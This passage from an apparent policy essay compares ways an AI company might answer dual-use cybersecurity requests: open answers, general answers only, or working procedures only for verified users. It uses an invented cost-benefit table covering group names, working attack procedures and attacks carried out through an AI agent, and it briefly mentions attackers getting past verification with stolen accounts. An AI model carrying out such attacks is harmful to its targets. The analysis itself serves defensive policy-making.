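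Emulation plans are harder to judge than reports because they contain executable steps. A defender can use one to test an alarm immediately, but it also leaves an attacker with less to do. In the documented cases, attackers learned from reports rather than emulation plans, and mostly learned how to avoid detection. These cases give little reason to withhold a group's name or techniques, but they are weak evidence that working steps are safe to publish, especially now that an AI agent can adapt them.

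### Open answers, less detail or selected users

People who favour open answers can point out that refusals are certain to hinder thousands of legitimate users, while attackers gain almost nothing from public facts. The security field has published such facts for years and still considers it worthwhile. For working code, the best argument for answering is that attackers can use another model. If so, answering adds very little to their chance of success at the fourth level too.

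Restricting detail targets the part of an answer that raises an attacker's chance of success. Users do not have to prove who they are, and a hospital that only needs to know what to look for in its logs loses little. Restricting access by user reduces the number of attackers who get the answer, while approved defenders can still get it in full.

The table below continues the invented example. A general answer keeps 40% of the value to defenders and 10% of the added chance for attackers, except when the request is to name a group, because that answer has no operational detail to remove. Verification approves 90% of legitimate users and 1% of attackers, and costs legitimate users $1 per request in time and paperwork.

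| Benefit minus harm, per 10,000 requests | Open answers | General answers only | Verified users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Naming a group | $4,900 | $4,900 | −$5,500 |
| 4. Supplying a working procedure | −$505,000 | $98,000 | $426,000 |
| 5. Carrying out the attack through an agent | −$8,020,000 | −$208,000 | $1,672,000 |

Verification does more harm than good when the answer is a group's name, but it does best at the upper levels. At the fifth level, it is worthwhile unless more than about 18% of attackers get past it, for example with stolen accounts. At the fourth, open answers would do better than verification if the added chance were below about 0.06 percentage points instead of 1. The disagreement over working code therefore depends largely on how much attackers can already get from other models.

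A company can also combine the two restrictions, giving general answers to everyone and working procedures only to approved users, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely do. Under these assumptions, the combination is worth about $346,000 at the fourth level, less than verification alone, because the general answers do more harm through the 99 unapproved attackers than good for the 990 unapproved defenders. It would do better than verification alone if a general answer kept less than 2% of the added chance instead of 10%. If Alder Vale's staff hadn't applied for approval before an attack, the combination would still let them find out what to look for in their logs.
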